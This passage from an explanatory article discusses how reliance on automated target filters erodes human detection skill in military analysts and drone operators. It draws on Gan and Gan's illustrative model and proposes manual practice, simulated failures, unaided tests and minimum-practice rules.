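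However, people taught to supervise still need the old skill if they have to use it to recognise a mistake. An analyst can't tell that a filter has labelled a farm truck as a launcher without knowing what a launcher looks like from above. Some other skills are dispensable. If a second, independent filter can take over when the first one fails, analysts may not need to know how to search 10,000 objects by eye. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which old skills supervisors still use. One could test this by planting errors in a filter's output and seeing whether supervisors who have done the job by hand catch more of them than those who haven't.

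### Why a better checker can leave a weaker backup

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research show with a mathematical model that the loss of skill Bainbridge describes could happen in careful organisations as well as in careless ones that forget to train people. In their model, people look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. An alert filter could play the same role as the checker.

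The model uses the sensitivity measure d′ and assumes that independent sources of evidence add up in its square:

d′² = untrained ability + skill + checker

Untrained ability is how well anyone could detect errors without special training, and skill is what practice and training add to it. When the checker fails, its term drops out of the model. The false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%, so the share of errors that people detect depends on d′, which measures how well they distinguish errors from non-errors.

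Extra evidence is worth less when there is already plenty of it. If a weak checker contributes 2.25 to the evidence and untrained ability contributes 0.25, people without trained skill detect 47% of errors. Adding skill of 5.12 raises that to 87%, so practice is worth paying for. With a strong checker that contributes 16, people without trained skill already detect 99.1%, and the same amount of skill adds less than one percentage point. Because practice takes time and money, the organisation with the strong checker stops doing it and lets most of the skill fade.

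| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are illustrative. Gan and Gan chose the strength of the checkers, the cost of practice and the rate at which skill fades, then calculated what an organisation would do to minimise its total costs. Nobody has observed the fall to 21.5% in a real organisation.

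The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every missed error. Its choice of the strong checker is reasonable by its own standard, because over a long period that includes breakdowns it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% with the weak checker. During breakdowns, however, it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one.

Minimising average cost suits an organisation whose checker breaks down at random. But in war, an enemy can jam or deceive the filter and then move its launchers, so that the most important targets appear when people are least able to find them. The model assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. Gan and Gan note that if errors are more common during breakdowns, minimising average cost leaves too little skill in reserve.

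The alternative is to set a minimum for unaided detection and accept any added cost. In the illustration, requiring people to detect at least half of the errors during any breakdown adds no cost with the weak or medium checker, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the strong checker, it raises total costs by about 15%. Another option is to accept more false alarms during a breakdown. Allowing a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% would raise detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. That may be acceptable when analysts are only looking for objects to photograph again, but it would be a terrible choice if each false alarm could lead to a strike.

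Two of the assumptions are especially important for military use. One is that everyone recognises the breakdown and starts rebuilding skill at once. But a filter that no longer detects launchers may stop sending alerts about them, and operators may not notice. The other is that human skill and the checker can replace each other. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, so a better tool need not weaken the human backup. The Japanese doctors who improved after using AI may be an example.

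### Practice without the automation

The most direct remedy is to turn the automation off for a while. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. For an analyst, the equivalent would be searching raw video for an hour every week, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

The analyst would have few targets to practise on. At 30 seconds per object, an hour covers 120 objects. If one object in 1,000 is a target, the analyst will see about one target in every eight hours of practice, or one every two months at about an hour a week. Useful practice therefore needs recorded footage with known targets, or planted ones, which also lets analysts learn afterwards what they missed.

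Drone operators should practise whatever they would have to do after a failure. The Ukrainian operators who fly the last few minutes by hand already get manual practice on every delivery. Operators whose drones have no hand controls would gain more from planning routes without the software. Casner's results support a simple drill in which the simulator freezes the map for two minutes and the operator says where each drone is and where it is going. This would take a few minutes of simulator time, far less than flying real aircraft by hand.

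Analysts can also stay in practice by recording their own judgement before they see the software's. Sánchez describes a similar habit for doctors, though as an untested idea. Recording a judgement first adds a little time to each decision, but it exercises analysts' judgement during normal work, including moral judgement about whether to strike. It can't preserve the skill of searching, because the filter has already selected what the analyst looks at.

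### Simulated failures

Simulators let crews rehearse failures that are too rare or dangerous to practice in real operations. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Operators may therefore be able to keep their manual skills without using them every day.

For drone operators, the simulator could drop a radio link, send one drone off course, or report a slightly wrong position. For analysts, it could make the filter stop detecting one kind of vehicle without warning. The filter failure is the more valuable exercise because it trains people to question why they aren't getting alerts.

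The sessions mainly require instructors, simulator time and crews who are away from their normal work. Writing the scenarios also takes effort, because operators will soon recognise a failure they have seen before. If every session contains a failure, operators will learn to expect one, which they don't on a real shift. Some sessions should therefore contain no failure, although a commander may find it hard to justify four hours of simulator time in which nothing goes wrong.

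### Unaided tests

Practice hours don't show whether people have kept their skill, so someone has to test them without the automation. Gan and Gan suggest using new cases with known answers, some with the error and some without, and counting false alarms as well as misses. Testing the same people with and without the filter shows what the filter adds. Testing the filter alone on recent material can also reveal whether it has become worse.

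A test with 100 targets and 100 harmless objects would take an analyst about 100 minutes at 30 seconds each. It could distinguish a very good analyst from a poor one, but it is too small to detect a gradual decline. A unit would need roughly 770 known targets in each of two tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 74%, the same six-point drop as in Poland. Ten analysts could share the targets, but the result would then describe the unit rather than any one analyst.

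A test in which half the objects are targets also exaggerates how well people will do on a real shift, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Planting a few fake launchers in the live video would be more realistic but also more dangerous, because someone would have to remove every fake before it reached the people who approve strikes.

### Minimum recent practice

Some civilian regulators make recent practice a condition of doing the job.

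| | Reactor operators in the US | Airline pilots in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days |
| Other requirements that Gan and Gan describe | A yearly operating test and yearly practice of specified abnormal events | – |
| After falling short of the minimum | 40 hours of supervised work before resuming | May not serve until current again |

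Both minimums measure activity rather than skill. Three landings mostly exercise the control skills that held up well in Casner's study, and they reveal little about whether a pilot can navigate without a map. A reactor operator gets credit even for a quiet shift, which is why the yearly test and practice in handling abnormal events matter.

Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations combine the three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for people who fall short. Each quarter, a drone operator might have to handle a set number of simulated failures, and an analyst might have to spend a set number of hours working with raw footage.

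A minimum number of practice hours would take more time from analysts' other work than it does from reactor operators', who meet their minimum largely by working normal shifts. If analysts had to spend the same 56 hours a quarter on unaided searching, they would lose about 11% of their working time, and a unit with 100 analysts would need about 12 more to keep up its output. A few hours a quarter on footage full of known targets might achieve as much, but nobody knows how many hours are enough.

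Rules on manual practice also require records of how often it happens. The aviation authority encouraged pilots to fly manually, but government auditors found in 2016 that it was not well placed to determine how often they did, so the effect was uncertain. Armed forces could avoid this problem fairly easily, since a control station can log when an operator switches the automation off.

Practice would be an obvious thing to cut in a war. The former official who spoke to Washington Technology said that pressure to find new targets grows after about two weeks, as forces work through their first list. A commander would then have good reason to put every analyst back on alerts, so analysts need enough skill beforehand to last through that period. If skill faded by 10% a month, a rate that Gan and Gan use only as an example, analysts who stopped practising for three months would have to start with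 about 1.37 times (1/0.9³) the minimum skill they needed at the end.
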